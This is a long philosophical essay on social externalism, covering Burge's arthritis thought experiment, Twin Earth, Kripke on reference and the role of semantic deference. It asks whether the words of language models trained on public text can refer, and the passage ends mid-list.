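# Social externalism, deference to a linguistic community, and language models trained on public text

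## What is social externalism, and why does it matter for language models?

In the philosophy of mind and language, social externalism is the view that what some of a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on how their community uses words. Tyler Burge (1979) gave the view its best-known defence in *Individualism and the mental*, using the case of a patient who mistakenly believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.

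Burge and his critics were arguing about people, but social externalism now also figures in a dispute about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because these models acquire their vocabulary largely from text that a community wrote. If a community's usage can determine what a half-informed patient is thinking about, perhaps the usage in the training text can determine what a model's words are about, even though the model has no body and has never been ill.

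### Content, extension and the surroundings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* calls what a person believes or fears the content of that belief or fear. Sentences have content too. The content of "arthritis is painful" is that arthritis is painful, which a person may believe, doubt or never have considered. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits.

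Two phrases can have the same extension but different contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates this with an example from the logician W. V. Quine. Suppose that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, so that "animal with a heart" and "animal with a kidney" have the same extension. John can still believe that every animal with a heart has a heart while having no opinion about kidneys, so the two phrases must contribute something different to the content of a belief. The arguments for externalism start with words that differ in extension. Such words also differ in content, and externalists hold that this is so even if the people who use them could not tell the difference.

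Individualism, which many philosophers call internalism, is the view that facts about a person alone determine the contents of that person's thoughts. On this view, two people who matched molecule for molecule would have to believe the same things. Externalism holds that at least some contents depend partly on the person's surroundings.

Donald Davidson introduced a useful comparison with sunburn. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun produced it, so an identical patch produced by a chemical would not be sunburn. The sunburn is on the skin, but whether it counts as sunburn depends on the sun. Externalists think that some beliefs work this way. Individualists can grant that the outside world causes beliefs and still hold that having a belief is an internal condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* points out that cancer is an internal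 condition of the body even when radiation causes it, and individualists think beliefs are like cancer in this respect.

Externalism about the physical environment comes from a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth might have had a duplicate on Twin Earth with the same sensations and inner monologue. Putnam argued that the word "water" nevertheless applied to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

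Burge's version holds the patient's body, history and ailment constant, and varies only how the people around him use the word "arthritis". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* separates natural kind externalism, which ties meaning to causal contact with things like water and gold, from social externalism, which ties the contents of thought to the norms of a social environment. The social version seems to suit language models better, because a system that learns from text alone has had no direct contact with water but has had more exposure to other people's usage than any human ever will.

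It is not clear how widely philosophers accept externalism. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now," but in a 2009 poll by PhilPapers, a philosophy database, 51.1% of respondents accepted or leaned toward externalism about mental content, 20% favored internalism, and the rest gave some other answer. The poll had no separate question about Burge's social version, so it doesn't directly measure how many philosophers think that a community's usage shapes what its members think.

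### Words, speakers and thoughts

Semantics pairs words with their meanings, while metasemantics studies what makes a word or thought have the meaning it has. The *Theories of Meaning* entry explains this division by comparing it to two tasks for an anthropologist who studies table manners. She can record which acts count as rude in a certain community, which corresponds to semantics. She can also ask what about the community makes those its rules and not some others, which corresponds to metasemantics. Social externalism is a metasemantic view, and the dispute about language models is mostly metasemantic too. People disagree about what it would take for "arthritis" in a model's output to have its ordinary meaning, not about what that meaning is.

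*Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (Saul Kripke, 1977) draws a further distinction, between what a person's words mean and what the person means by them. In one of Kripke's examples, given in the notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, someone remarks that the cops are around the corner. The words mean that the police are around the corner, but the speaker, who might be a burglar, may well have meant that it was time to leave. Reference divides in the same way. In another of Kripke's examples, two people see Smith in the distance, take him for Jones, and agree that Jones is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, as it always does in their language, and this is word reference. But in a sense they were talking about Smith, the man they were looking at, and this is speaker reference. A word can have word reference regardless of what a particular speaker has in mind, so it matters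 that people discussing language models say which kind of reference they mean.

Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words, and Colin McGinn and Burge extended it to beliefs. The extension relies on how people report beliefs. We say what someone believes by putting a sentence after the word "that", as in "she believes that water is wet", and we normally take the content of the sentence to be the content of the belief. If "water is wet" has one content on Earth and another on Twin Earth, the duplicates who sincerely utter it have different beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, one way Burge went beyond Putnam was by making a claim about the nature of mental states themselves.

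The step from words to beliefs assumes that there is a believer. This is a safe assumption for people, and hardly anyone states it. For language models it is disputed, so even if an argument succeeds for a model's words, we may not be able to conclude anything from it about the model's thoughts, or about whether it has any.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for turning text into predictions. Developers begin by collecting text such as books, websites, encyclopedias, academic articles and computer code. Software splits this text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The pieces need not be meaningful. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, split "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and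 "ysics".

The model is then trained to predict the next token. Given "The cat is on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its parameters start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the next word was "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.7. If the model gave it 0.01, the error is about 4.6. After billions of these steps, the model can continue almost any text fluently. No one ever tells it what "mat" stands for, and it encounters the word only alongside other words.

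A system that has learned only to continue text has no built-in preference for true or helpful answers, so developers add a further stage called post-training. In one widely used method, people rank several of the model's responses to the same request. A second model learns from these rankings to score any response, and the training procedure then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. Developers also train the model on worked examples of instructions and good answers, and on tasks where a program can check the result. Post-training is interesting for social externalism because people react to the model's own sentences, which they did not do in the earlier training. But it seems doubtful that this amounts to anything like correcting a speaker, since the people who rank responses mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless and seldom how it uses a word.

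Many current models take in more than text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the term for systems that may process images, code and commands to other software as well as language. They describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", a program that calls the model repeatedly, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back. Much of the philosophical writing is about an older kind of system that learned from text and only produced more text.

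Pictures and tools give a model some contact with the world, which weakens the objection that it has access only to words. They help less with the social question of what a word means in a community. A photograph of a swollen knee does not show whether "arthritis" also covers pains in the thigh. That depends on how people use the word, which a model has to learn from them, just as people learn it from each other.

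### Two questions about a model

When a language model produces the sentence "Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints," we can ask two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the words have their usual meaning, so that "arthritis" refers to arthritis and the sentence is true. The second is whether the model has the concept of arthritis, so that it can think about the disease at all.

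A speaker's words can have their usual meaning even when she lacks the concepts they express. Suppose a traveller who doesn't know the local language reads out a random line from the medical page of her phrasebook, which says that she has brucellosis. She has never heard of the disease under any name and has no thoughts about it, yet her words have their usual meaning, and a doctor who overheard her would understand them correctly. It is also possible to have the concept without producing meaningful words, as when she wants the railway station but garbles the line so badly that it belongs to no language. A language model might be in the position of the traveller reading the medical page for every word it uses. Or it might be more like Burge's patient, who has the concept of arthritis but is wrong about where the disease can occur.

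In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." A logic student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke is wrong about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, whereas the ants' trail is not about anyone. If a model prints the sentence, is its output like Luke's text or like the trail? The answer affects whether we can call the model mistaken. If the model's "Peano" refers to Peano, the sentence is false and a logician can correct it. If the name refers to nobody, the sentence makes no false claim about Peano, and any such claim comes from the reader's interpretation.

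Mandelkern and Linzen favour the comparison with Luke but do not claim to have proved it. On their account, Luke's word refers because he belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name leads back to Peano, and his own knowledge of Peano contributes almost nothing. They set aside whether the model itself refers, which is a question about speaker reference.

If externalism is right, examining a language model may not be enough to determine what its words refer to. Imagine that computers existed in 1750, and that engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each trained a model on identical text. The two models could end up with identical parameters. If their words refer at all, an externalist should say that "water" refers to H2O in the Earth model's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth model's output. Examining the parameters would not reveal this difference. An individualist about models would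 have to assign both models the same contents, or none.

Philosophers have defended several of these combinations. *Making AI Intelligible*, a 2021 book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, belongs to a group of accounts that *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises as holding that a model's outputs can have content even though the system has no mental states. These accounts don't require the model to have concepts. Patrick Butlin went further in 2021. Millière and Buckner cite his work for the idea that a model could have concepts with the same content as ours because training adjusts its use of words to fit human usage. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, though, he accepted that words refer in the case of chatbots but not in the case of bare language models.

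*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the words a language model produces have no meaning. Its reply to externalists draws on Kripke, one of the founders of externalism. He held that a speaker who picks up a name from others must intend to use it with the reference it has for them. Mandelkern and Linzen concede that reference may require some such intention, perhaps only the slight, unspoken kind a small child has, and they leave open whether a language model can have one.

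## What does the arthritis case show?

Burge starts with a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. The man thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, that there are several kinds, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He is right about most of this, but he also thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this can't be, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which the man could have learned from any dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

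In the second step, Burge changes the community and keeps the patient the same. The man has the same body, ailments and sensations, and the same words run through his head. As before, he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading and never heard anything to suggest that it could or couldn't apply to a thigh. But in this community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople also use the word for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. They may never have singled out inflammations of the joints as a family of diseases, or they may have another word for them that few laypeople use. Philosophers often call the wider class of ailments "tharthritis".

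In the third step, Burge concludes that the man in this second situation lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs that we would report using the word "arthritis". He doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. None of his words means arthritis, and it is hard to see where else he could have got the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about tharthritis.

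Burge remarks that the patient's beliefs in the two situations would have differed even if he had dropped dead as soon as he voiced his fear, so the doctor's correction isn't essential to the difference. But the patient accepts the correction as news about the disease he has been worrying about, which suggests that he was thinking about arthritis all along. Whether his readiness to accept it is also part of the reason his thoughts were about arthritis is a separate question about deference.

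### The argument in premises

The case gives an argument against individualism:

1. The patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, although he does not fully understand what arthritis is. (This premise carries most of the weight.)
2. He could have had the same body, history, sensations and dispositions in a community that correctly applies the word "arthritis" to a wider class of ailments.
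3. In that community the word would not mean arthritis and he would have no other way of acquiring the concept, so he would have no beliefs about arthritis.
4. Therefore the contents of his beliefs depend partly on how his community uses words, and individualism is false.

Premise 1 is that a person can have a concept while being ignorant of or mistaken about what it applies to. Burge called this possibility of incomplete understanding "the key to the thought experiment". If the patient never had any beliefs about arthritis, a change in his community could not remove them.

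The conclusion follows from the premises, but Burge didn't claim to have proved them. Sawyer (2003) stresses in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that an individualist can describe the second community differently without contradicting anything in the story. In Sawyer's view, the individualist must then reinterpret a great deal of what people say. Premises 1 and 3 rest on our sense of how we would ordinarily report the patient's beliefs, which some people may not share. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experimental philosophers who tested thought experiments of this kind elicited different intuitions, and that Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich concluded in 2009 that intuitions don't settle which theory of reference is correct. Their best-known experiments were about proper names, so they bear on the arthritis case only indirectly.

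Premise 3 is where Burge goes beyond Putnam's argument about water. Mohan Matthen explains the difference in a review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Water is a natural kind, so someone can define "water" by pointing to a sample and saying "that kind of stuff", and the word will then apply to whatever has the same nature. Pointing to a sample can't define "n-water", a word for water found in North America, because the definition would cover water everywhere. The word needs an explicit condition that restricts it to North America. Matthen thinks "arthritis" also needs an explicit condition, because it covers an assortment of diseases that have only their symptoms in common and are grouped by a definition. The conventions of the patient's community must therefore restrict his word to the joints, since neither nature nor his own understanding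 does, even though he wasn't thinking about those conventions at all.

### How far the argument reaches

Burge thought that his argument would work with almost any kind of word in place of "arthritis". His list includes words for artifacts, colors, social roles, historical styles and physical movements. A client who thinks that a contract must be written and signed has a false belief about contracts. A shopper who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" can still want a sofa, and a diner who is wrong about which cuts of meat count as brisket can still order brisket. In each case, we can imagine a second community in which the mistaken use is correct.

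It is less clear that the argument covers every speaker. McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, points out that it relies on the patient's poor understanding, so it shows at most that the contents of a person's thoughts depend on the community when their understanding is inadequate. He imagines a doctor called Arthur who researches joint diseases in a community that has no word for arthritis. Arthur has worked out the concept by himself and hasn't yet named it. His belief that arthritis is painful doesn't seem to depend on anyone else's usage. An externalist could reply that Arthur learned words such as "joint" and "inflammation" from other people, but he may fully understand those too. Arthur's case is compatible with social externalism, which says only that some contents depend on the community. It is a problem for the stronger claim that all of them do, which McKinsey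 says many of Burge's followers wrongly draw from the arthritis case.

Burge reversed the case to try to extend the argument to people who understand their words. In the first situation, the patient belongs to our community and knows that arthritis affects only the joints. In the second, he has the same history, but the doctors around him use "arthritis" for any rheumatoid ailment. He is surprised when one of them says that he has arthritis in his thigh, and he accepts the correction. Burge judges that in this second situation, neither the patient nor his doctor would be using the concept of arthritis.

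McKinsey finds this absurd. He imagines going to bed with a perfect grasp of the concept of arthritis. While he sleeps, the Society of Rheumatologists votes to use the word for all rheumatoid ailments, and everyone else hears about it on the news. He thinks he would surely still have the concept when he woke up. Burge could agree about the sleeper, because he holds that a person moved suddenly from Earth to Twin Earth would normally keep their old contents for a while. The reversed patient differs because he has spent his whole life among people who use the word broadly.

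The reversed case is less convincing than the original. The patient has always thought of his ailment as one that occurs only in joints, which seems to be enough for him to have the ordinary concept of arthritis. He may also have the community's broader concept, since he accepts the doctor's correction. But Burge's argument works only if he lacks the ordinary concept, which the story doesn't make obvious.

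### A speaker who understands the word

In a later paper, *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), Burge describes a speaker who has no gap in his understanding. He uses the word "sofa" reliably and knows what everyone says about sofas, but he comes to suspect that everyone is wrong. He theorizes that sofas are works of art or religious artifacts, not furniture for sitting on. He proposes reasonable tests of the theory, which turns out to be false.

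A's duplicate, B, lives where the things that look like sofas are works of art or religious artifacts, and most of them would collapse if a person sat on them. Sawyer calls these objects "safos". B mistakenly assumes that most people around him think of safos as furniture, and he begins to doubt that view, just as A does about sofas. B's doubt is correct, whereas A's is mistaken, although A is right about what his own community thinks. A and B are physically alike but have different beliefs, and neither has misunderstood a word.

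Sawyer concludes that social externalism doesn't depend on incomplete understanding. She thinks both cases rest on the more general principle that the things a concept refers to help make it the concept it is. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, classifies the sofa case differently. He says someone who has stopped believing that sofas are for sitting on has arguably lost his mastery of the concept. They disagree about whether mastering a concept means only being able to pick out the right things, which A can still do, or also accepting the central truths about them.

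The sofa case is also doubtful support for a social form of externalism. A and B live among different objects, as Putnam's speakers do, and this difference seems to account for much of the result. Burge drew a similar lesson. If a competent speaker can coherently doubt what the whole community says about sofas, then agreement within the community isn't the final authority on what the concept applies to. Sawyer accepts that "broad physical externalism" might be a better name for the result, but thinks this matters little because the argument covers just as many words either way. It matters more to someone who wants to know what a community's usage can contribute independently of the surrounding objects, and the arthritis case is more useful for that purpose.

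### A mistake about a word, or a private concept

Perhaps the patient is wrong only about the word. On this view, his false belief is that the word "arthritis" applies to the trouble in his thigh. The duplicate in the other community has the same belief about the word and is right, so the two men would differ only in whether that belief is true.

The patient does have a false belief about the word. Burge thinks that he also has one about his thigh, and rejects the idea that conceptual errors involve no error about the world. The patient's reaction to his doctor supports this. If he had only used the wrong label, he might have answered that he has the same thing in his thigh as in his ankles, whatever doctors call it. Instead he gives up his diagnosis. The objection also deals only with the belief about the thigh. When the patient says that his father had arthritis, he isn't misapplying the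 word, yet Burge holds that the duplicate lacks this belief too. An individualist could say that this belief is also partly about a word, for example that his father had whatever doctors call "arthritis". That is possible, but a man who worries about inheriting a disease doesn't usually seem to be thinking about a word.

In *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, Wikforss describes Donald Davidson's different view. Suppose Davidson thinks that inflammation of the joints counts as arthritis only if calcium deposits caused it, while his friend knows better. Both say "Carl has arthritis." According to Davidson, it would be misleading to report that they both believe Carl has arthritis without adding that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. On this view, the two men have different thoughts. By the same reasoning, Burge's patient would have a private concept that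 applies to the condition in his thigh, so his belief would be true.

Kent Bach similarly argued that the patient's odd inferences are evidence that he has some concept other than arthritis. Burge admits that people who only partly understand a concept also have another content that roughly captures their understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is then little reason to insist that the patient also has the concept of arthritis.

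One reason is that the patient and his doctor disagree. If each has his own concept, the patient was right about tharthritis, the doctor was right about arthritis, and the patient had no belief to give up. Wikforss, though a critic of Burge, presses this point against Davidson. People hold countless different opinions about the causes of arthritis and the leaves of elms, and if every difference gave them different concepts, they could hardly ever share a belief or disagree about one. Davidson's own example also suggests that his conclusion is too strong. The sentence that is supposed to prevent the misunderstanding, that Davidson thinks *arthritis* must come from calcium deposits, describes his eccentric opinion as one about arthritis, as Burge would.

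Some speakers have private meanings. *Individualism and Interpretation* describes a person who insists on calling stools "chairs" after others have pointed out that this isn't standard, and who warns new acquaintances about it. It would be perverse to say that this person falsely believes that stools are chairs. Burge's patient, by contrast, means to talk about the condition his doctor treats, and he changes his mind when he learns that he is wrong.

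One compromise gives the patient's thoughts two kinds of content. Wide content, which depends on his surroundings, determines whether his belief is true. Narrow content depends on him alone, and he shares it with his duplicate. On David Chalmers's version, the narrow content of the patient's "arthritis" thoughts covers pains in the thigh in both communities, since nothing the patient knows rules them out. Matthen reports Burge's reply that any words we could use to state a narrow content would themselves depend on a wider environment for their meaning. Even if Chalmers can answer this, the compromise leaves much of Burge's conclusion intact. Wikforss calls it an admission of partial defeat for the individualist, because an individualist who accepts it concedes that the community determines what the patient's word refers to.

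### Are the belief reports literal?

McKinsey accepts the sentence "He believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" but thinks that philosophers have misread it. A belief report can use a word to say how a person thinks of something (the *de dicto* reading) or only to say which thing the person is thinking about (the *de re* reading). McKinsey favors the *de re* reading here, on which the patient believes of arthritis that he has it in his thigh. This can be true even if the patient lacks the concept of arthritis. He only has to be able to refer to the disease somehow, perhaps as what doctors mean by "arthritis".

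Burge agrees that some belief reports, read this way, do not threaten individualism. In *Other Bodies* (1982) he imagines Alfred, who believes of an apple in front of him that it is wholesome. If an identical-looking apple with a rotten core had been in its place, Alfred's belief would have been false, but his state of mind would have been the same. He would have been applying the same content to a different apple. McKinsey in effect proposes that the patient and his duplicate are like Alfred with the two apples.

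Burge answers that "arthritis" in the report does more than pick out a disease. *Other Bodies* makes the point about water. A man can hope that there is some water nearby without hoping that there is some of the liquid that the Bible describes as flowing from a rock when Moses struck it, although this is the same liquid. Since we can't replace "water" with the longer description, the word must partly describe how the man is thinking. Burge holds that "arthritis" works the same way in reports about the patient. McKinsey replies that this is the very point in dispute. He also argues that if "arthritis" means inflammation of the joints, then on the *de dicto* reading the patient believes that he has inflammation of the joints in his thigh, which is too absurd for anyone to believe.

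McKinsey's argument assumes that we can always replace a word in a belief report with its definition. Burge denies this, and cases unrelated to externalism support him. A person can wonder whether a fortnight is fourteen days without wondering whether fourteen days are fourteen days. If so, the patient can think that he has arthritis in his thigh without having the absurd belief that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh.

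McKinsey also returns to the community that has no word for arthritis. Arthur tells a hypochondriac friend, Oscar, about a painful joint condition he has been studying, and Oscar bets that he has that condition in his thigh. It seems right to say that Oscar believes he has arthritis in his thigh, though he has neither the concept of arthritis nor a word for it. This shows that we sometimes use belief reports as McKinsey describes, but not that we do so in Burge's case, where the patient has a word for the disease and many true beliefs that he expresses with it.

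McKinsey has a fallback in case Burge is right about the reports. A person could then believe that arthritis is painful either by fully understanding the concept, as Arthur does, or by partly understanding it in a community that has a word for it. An individualist who wants to describe a person's mind without mentioning the community could add "with complete understanding of all the concepts involved" to a belief report. This would protect individualism about people like Arthur, but it would concede that Burge's patient has beliefs about arthritis that depend on other people.

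### Does incomplete understanding make sense?

Some critics deny that a person can think with a concept he doesn't fully understand. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* says that social externalism has a very peculiar consequence, namely that a person who misapplies a concept still has the right one merely because he is willing to follow correct usage. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, argued that the patient and his duplicate have the same dispositions to behave in both situations, so their thoughts have the same content. An externalist will answer that this assumes what Burge denies, since his case is meant to show that two people with the same dispositions can have different beliefs.

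Greenberg also gives examples that don't involve patients. Isaac Newton used the mathematical concept of a limit in developing the calculus and had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series. But his attempts to explain the concept were confused, and nobody else at the time understood it any better. Similarly, some judges weighed the cost of a precaution against its expected utility before most judges had encountered any economic theory. If having a concept required mastering it, Newton would have had no thoughts about limits. Greenberg concedes that ordinary ways of talking don't settle the matter, because a critic can treat all such reports of people's thoughts as a convenient manner of speaking. The critic would still have to explain why so many of these reports shouldn't be taken literally.

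Matthen's review gives a further reason for tolerating incomplete understanding. When Burge was writing, some philosophers of science held that changing a theory changes the meanings of its terms. On their view, "mass" meant one thing for Newton and another for Einstein, so relativity didn't contradict classical mechanics. Matthen calls this nonsense, and says that because such ideas were circulating, Burge spent some thirty pages defending a claim that seems mild today.

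Wikforss has a subtler objection. She grants premise 1, that the patient has a false belief about arthritis, but denies premise 3. Suppose the second community's doctors have discovered that the virus behind inflamed joints also inflames ligaments, and now call both conditions "arthritis". Then the word may mean the same in both communities, and they have different theories of one disease. The patient and his duplicate would share a belief, and the individualist would have nothing to explain. To rule this out, Burge has to say that "arthritis affects only the joints" is true by definition and not part of medical theory. But he also says he agrees with Quine, who denied that there is a sharp line between definition and theory. Wikforss argues that appealing to the dictionary doesn't help, because dictionaries change when theories do.

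Sawyer answers a later version of this objection by saying that Burge may stipulate, since the thought experiment is his, that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. We might be unable to tell whether a real patient had a false belief or our doctors had a false theory, but that is a point about what we know. Wikforss had already considered a reply of this kind and objected that Burge relies on our intuitions about English, so he can't make up the rules of the language.

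Wikforss may be right about "arthritis", since medicine does sometimes redraw the boundaries of a disease. But Burge needs only some words for which her alternative is implausible, and these are easy to find. For example, a speaker might think that a fortnight lasts ten days. A community that uses "fortnight" for ten days has a different word from ours, not a rival theory about how long fortnights are. If the mistaken speaker can still believe that her holiday starts in a fortnight, Burge's argument works in her case. Wikforss would presumably reply that the speaker has misunderstood the word and needs reinterpreting, but that reply uses private concepts to explain ordinary mistakes, which Wikforss set out to avoid.

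### What the argument takes for granted

Burge describes his patient as "generally competent in English, rational and intelligent", and the argument depends on this. He contrasts the patient with a speaker who thinks an orangutan is a kind of fruit drink. It would be misleading to report this speaker as believing that he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. His use of the word is so far off that he lacks the concept, even though he belongs to an English-speaking community. Wikforss thinks cases like this favor the individualist. In her view, the patient has the concept of arthritis because most of what he says about arthritis is true, not because he relies on experts.

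Burge attributes the community's concept of arthritis to a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, but he is reluctant to attribute the concept of an orangutan to someone who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink. A speaker therefore has to understand a word to some degree, though Burge never says exactly how much, before the community's usage can settle what his thoughts are about.

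Premise 1 also assumes that the patient has beliefs. In the story, he and his duplicate have fears, pains and opinions from the start, and the question is what makes some of those opinions about arthritis and not tharthritis. The story includes no test for whether something has opinions at all, which is what people dispute about language models.

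## What is deference, and do human speakers need it?

To defer to someone is to let their judgement replace one's own. Burge's patient seems to do this when he accepts that arthritis affects only the joints, and many philosophers think social externalism depends on this attitude. On their view, his word "arthritis" means arthritis because he is willing to let it mean what it means for other people. Some externalists think it would have meant arthritis whatever his attitude. If speakers must defer to share meanings with their community, then anything that can't defer, perhaps including a language model, doesn't share them.

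### Deferring about facts and about meanings

Epistemic deference is believing what better-informed people say about a subject, or imply by what they do. It doesn't require language. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, mentions a deer hunt in which a novice follows an experienced hunter's turns, though the hunter never speaks.

Semantic deference is letting one's word mean what it means for others. In Thuns's example, a speaker who tends to mix up the words "cucumber" and "courgette" has put some cucumbers in the fridge and says that there are courgettes in there. His statement is false, even though he had the cucumbers in mind. Thuns thinks that speakers generally recognise this, and that their willingness to accept correction shows that they don't think the meanings of their words are up to them.

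A patient can defer to her doctor about whether she has a disease without deferring to him about what the disease's name means. Thuns imagines a doctor who is good at recognising arthritis from its symptoms but has many false beliefs about what the disease is. His patient trusts his diagnosis, which is epistemic deference. But when she tells her friends that she has arthritis, she means the disease that modern medicine describes under that name, not whatever her doctor thinks it is. Her semantic deference is therefore to medical experts in general.

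Thuns borrows an example from Andrew Woodfield that shows why the distinction matters. A teacher tells a schoolboy, Alf, that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A synecdoche is a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, as in "all hands on deck", but the teacher wrongly uses the word for a wider class of figures. Alf repeats the claim to a linguist, who says that Cicero used very few synecdoches, and Alf takes back his claim. If Alf's word had meant what his teacher meant by it, he and the linguist would have been talking about different things, and he would have had nothing to take back. It makes more sense to say that Alf deferred to his teacher about Cicero and to scholars of rhetoric about the meaning of the word.

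It is harder to say what goes on in a person's mind when they defer semantically. In *Outsourcing Concepts*, O'Madagain discusses Ned, who thinks narcolepsy is a disease of the nose. On the standard account, Ned thinks of narcolepsy as whatever the local experts mean by "narcolepsy". O'Madagain objects that Ned might sincerely deny that he was thinking about a word at all. Young children can also learn that electricity is dangerous before they have any concept of meaning or reference. And if Ned and his doctor disagree about a single thought, the doctor must also be thinking of narcolepsy as whatever she herself means by "narcolepsy", which is absurd. So if ordinary speakers do defer, most probably do so without thinking about words or experts.

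### Putnam's experts and Kripke's chain

Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees were exactly the same. But his word "elm" still referred to elms, and his word "beech" to beeches. He explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word "gold", but they don't all need to know how to test for it, because they can rely on people who do. The community as a whole has the ability to tell what a word applies to, and most speakers have only a share of it. Engelhardt (2019) points out in *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* that, for Putnam, the "sociolinguistic state of the collective linguistic body" fixes the extension of such a word, not anything in the average speaker's mind.

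Kripke's account of names relies on a causal chain between speakers rather than on experts. Parents name a baby and use the name with their friends, who use it with other people, and the chain can reach speakers who know almost nothing about the person. Kripke added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. In his example, a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so he isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark.

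Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye (2012) apply the same idea to concepts. They say that most public concepts already have a reference when we acquire them, and that we aim to use them with the reference they have in our community. They call this deference and note that it doesn't require anyone to be an expert. They also admit that describing it as recognising that others use a concept and wanting to use the same one makes it sound more intellectual than it is.

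Who or what a speaker defers to may depend on the word. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, think that speakers who use "arthritis" defer to a medical definition. There is no expert definition of "game", so speakers defer to how the whole community uses it. With "water", they defer to the nature of the substance, which in practice means deferring to scientists, and ultimately to future scientists who will know more about it than anyone does now. Sometimes people don't defer at all. Two parents who argue about whether their son is a "geek" may each be relying on their own idea of what a geek is.

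François Recanati held that a deferential use of a word has content only if the chain of deference ends with someone who uses the word without deferring. This would explain what goes wrong in Woodfield's example of a religious sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon were "alpha-enlightened", although not even their guru understands the phrase. But Woodfield also points out that scientists working together on a disease may all defer to one another, each for different reasons, yet their word for it still has content. Thuns concludes that we should drop Recanati's requirement.

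### Externalism without deference

In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch argue that speakers don't have to defer to anyone, whether experts or the community, a position they call pure externalism. Kripke argued that people can refer to Gödel even if they know nothing about him or have only false beliefs about him. Cappelen and Deutsch think that an externalist who accepts this shouldn't require every speaker to have an attitude of deference, because that replaces one requirement on what is in the speaker's head with another.

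Cappelen and Deutsch begin by noting that Putnam's *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* never uses the word "deference". Putnam does write that ordinary speakers can "rely on" others to recognise gold, but they take this as a point about knowledge. If you want to know whether your ring is gold, you may have to ask somebody. They deny that Putnam was saying anything about how the word "gold" gets its meaning.

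This seems right about that phrase, but Putnam also said that the state of the community fixes the word's extension. Engelhardt argues that the existence of botanists who can tell elms from beeches isn't enough to fix it. If everyone else followed people who treated the two words as interchangeable, "elm" and "beech" would presumably have the same extension. So how speakers relate to the botanists must matter too. Engelhardt calls this relation systematic semantic deference. He means a pattern across a whole community, and he allows that individuals may take part in it without intending to.

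Cappelen and Deutsch then ask who the experts on "arthritis" would be. Some of the people who know most about arthritis speak only Mandarin and have never heard the English word, so it is hard to see how they could determine what it means. Linguists may know all about the word's history and grammar but no more about joints than Burge's patient does. Even doctors who speak English, the natural candidates, might misuse the word. A leading rheumatologist who learned English late might think that "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints, and her English-speaking colleagues might use a Latin term at work and be careless with the ordinary word. If we count only doctors who use "arthritis" correctly as experts, we assume that the word already has a correct use, so deference to experts can't be what gives it one.

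This is a strong objection to the idea that a word means whatever individual experts use it to mean. It is weaker against De Brabanter and Leclercq, who think the patient defers to a definition. One rheumatologist's mistake doesn't change a definition her whole profession shares. But we still need to know why that profession's definition determines what English speakers mean by the word.

Even if we could identify the experts, Cappelen and Deutsch think that people can use a word normally without deferring to them. They describe several kinds of speaker:

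- Some people want to defer to experts on arthritis but think that the experts are religious gurus.
- Some have a mistaken idea of what deferring involves. They might think, for example, that it is enough to say "yes" to whatever an expert says.
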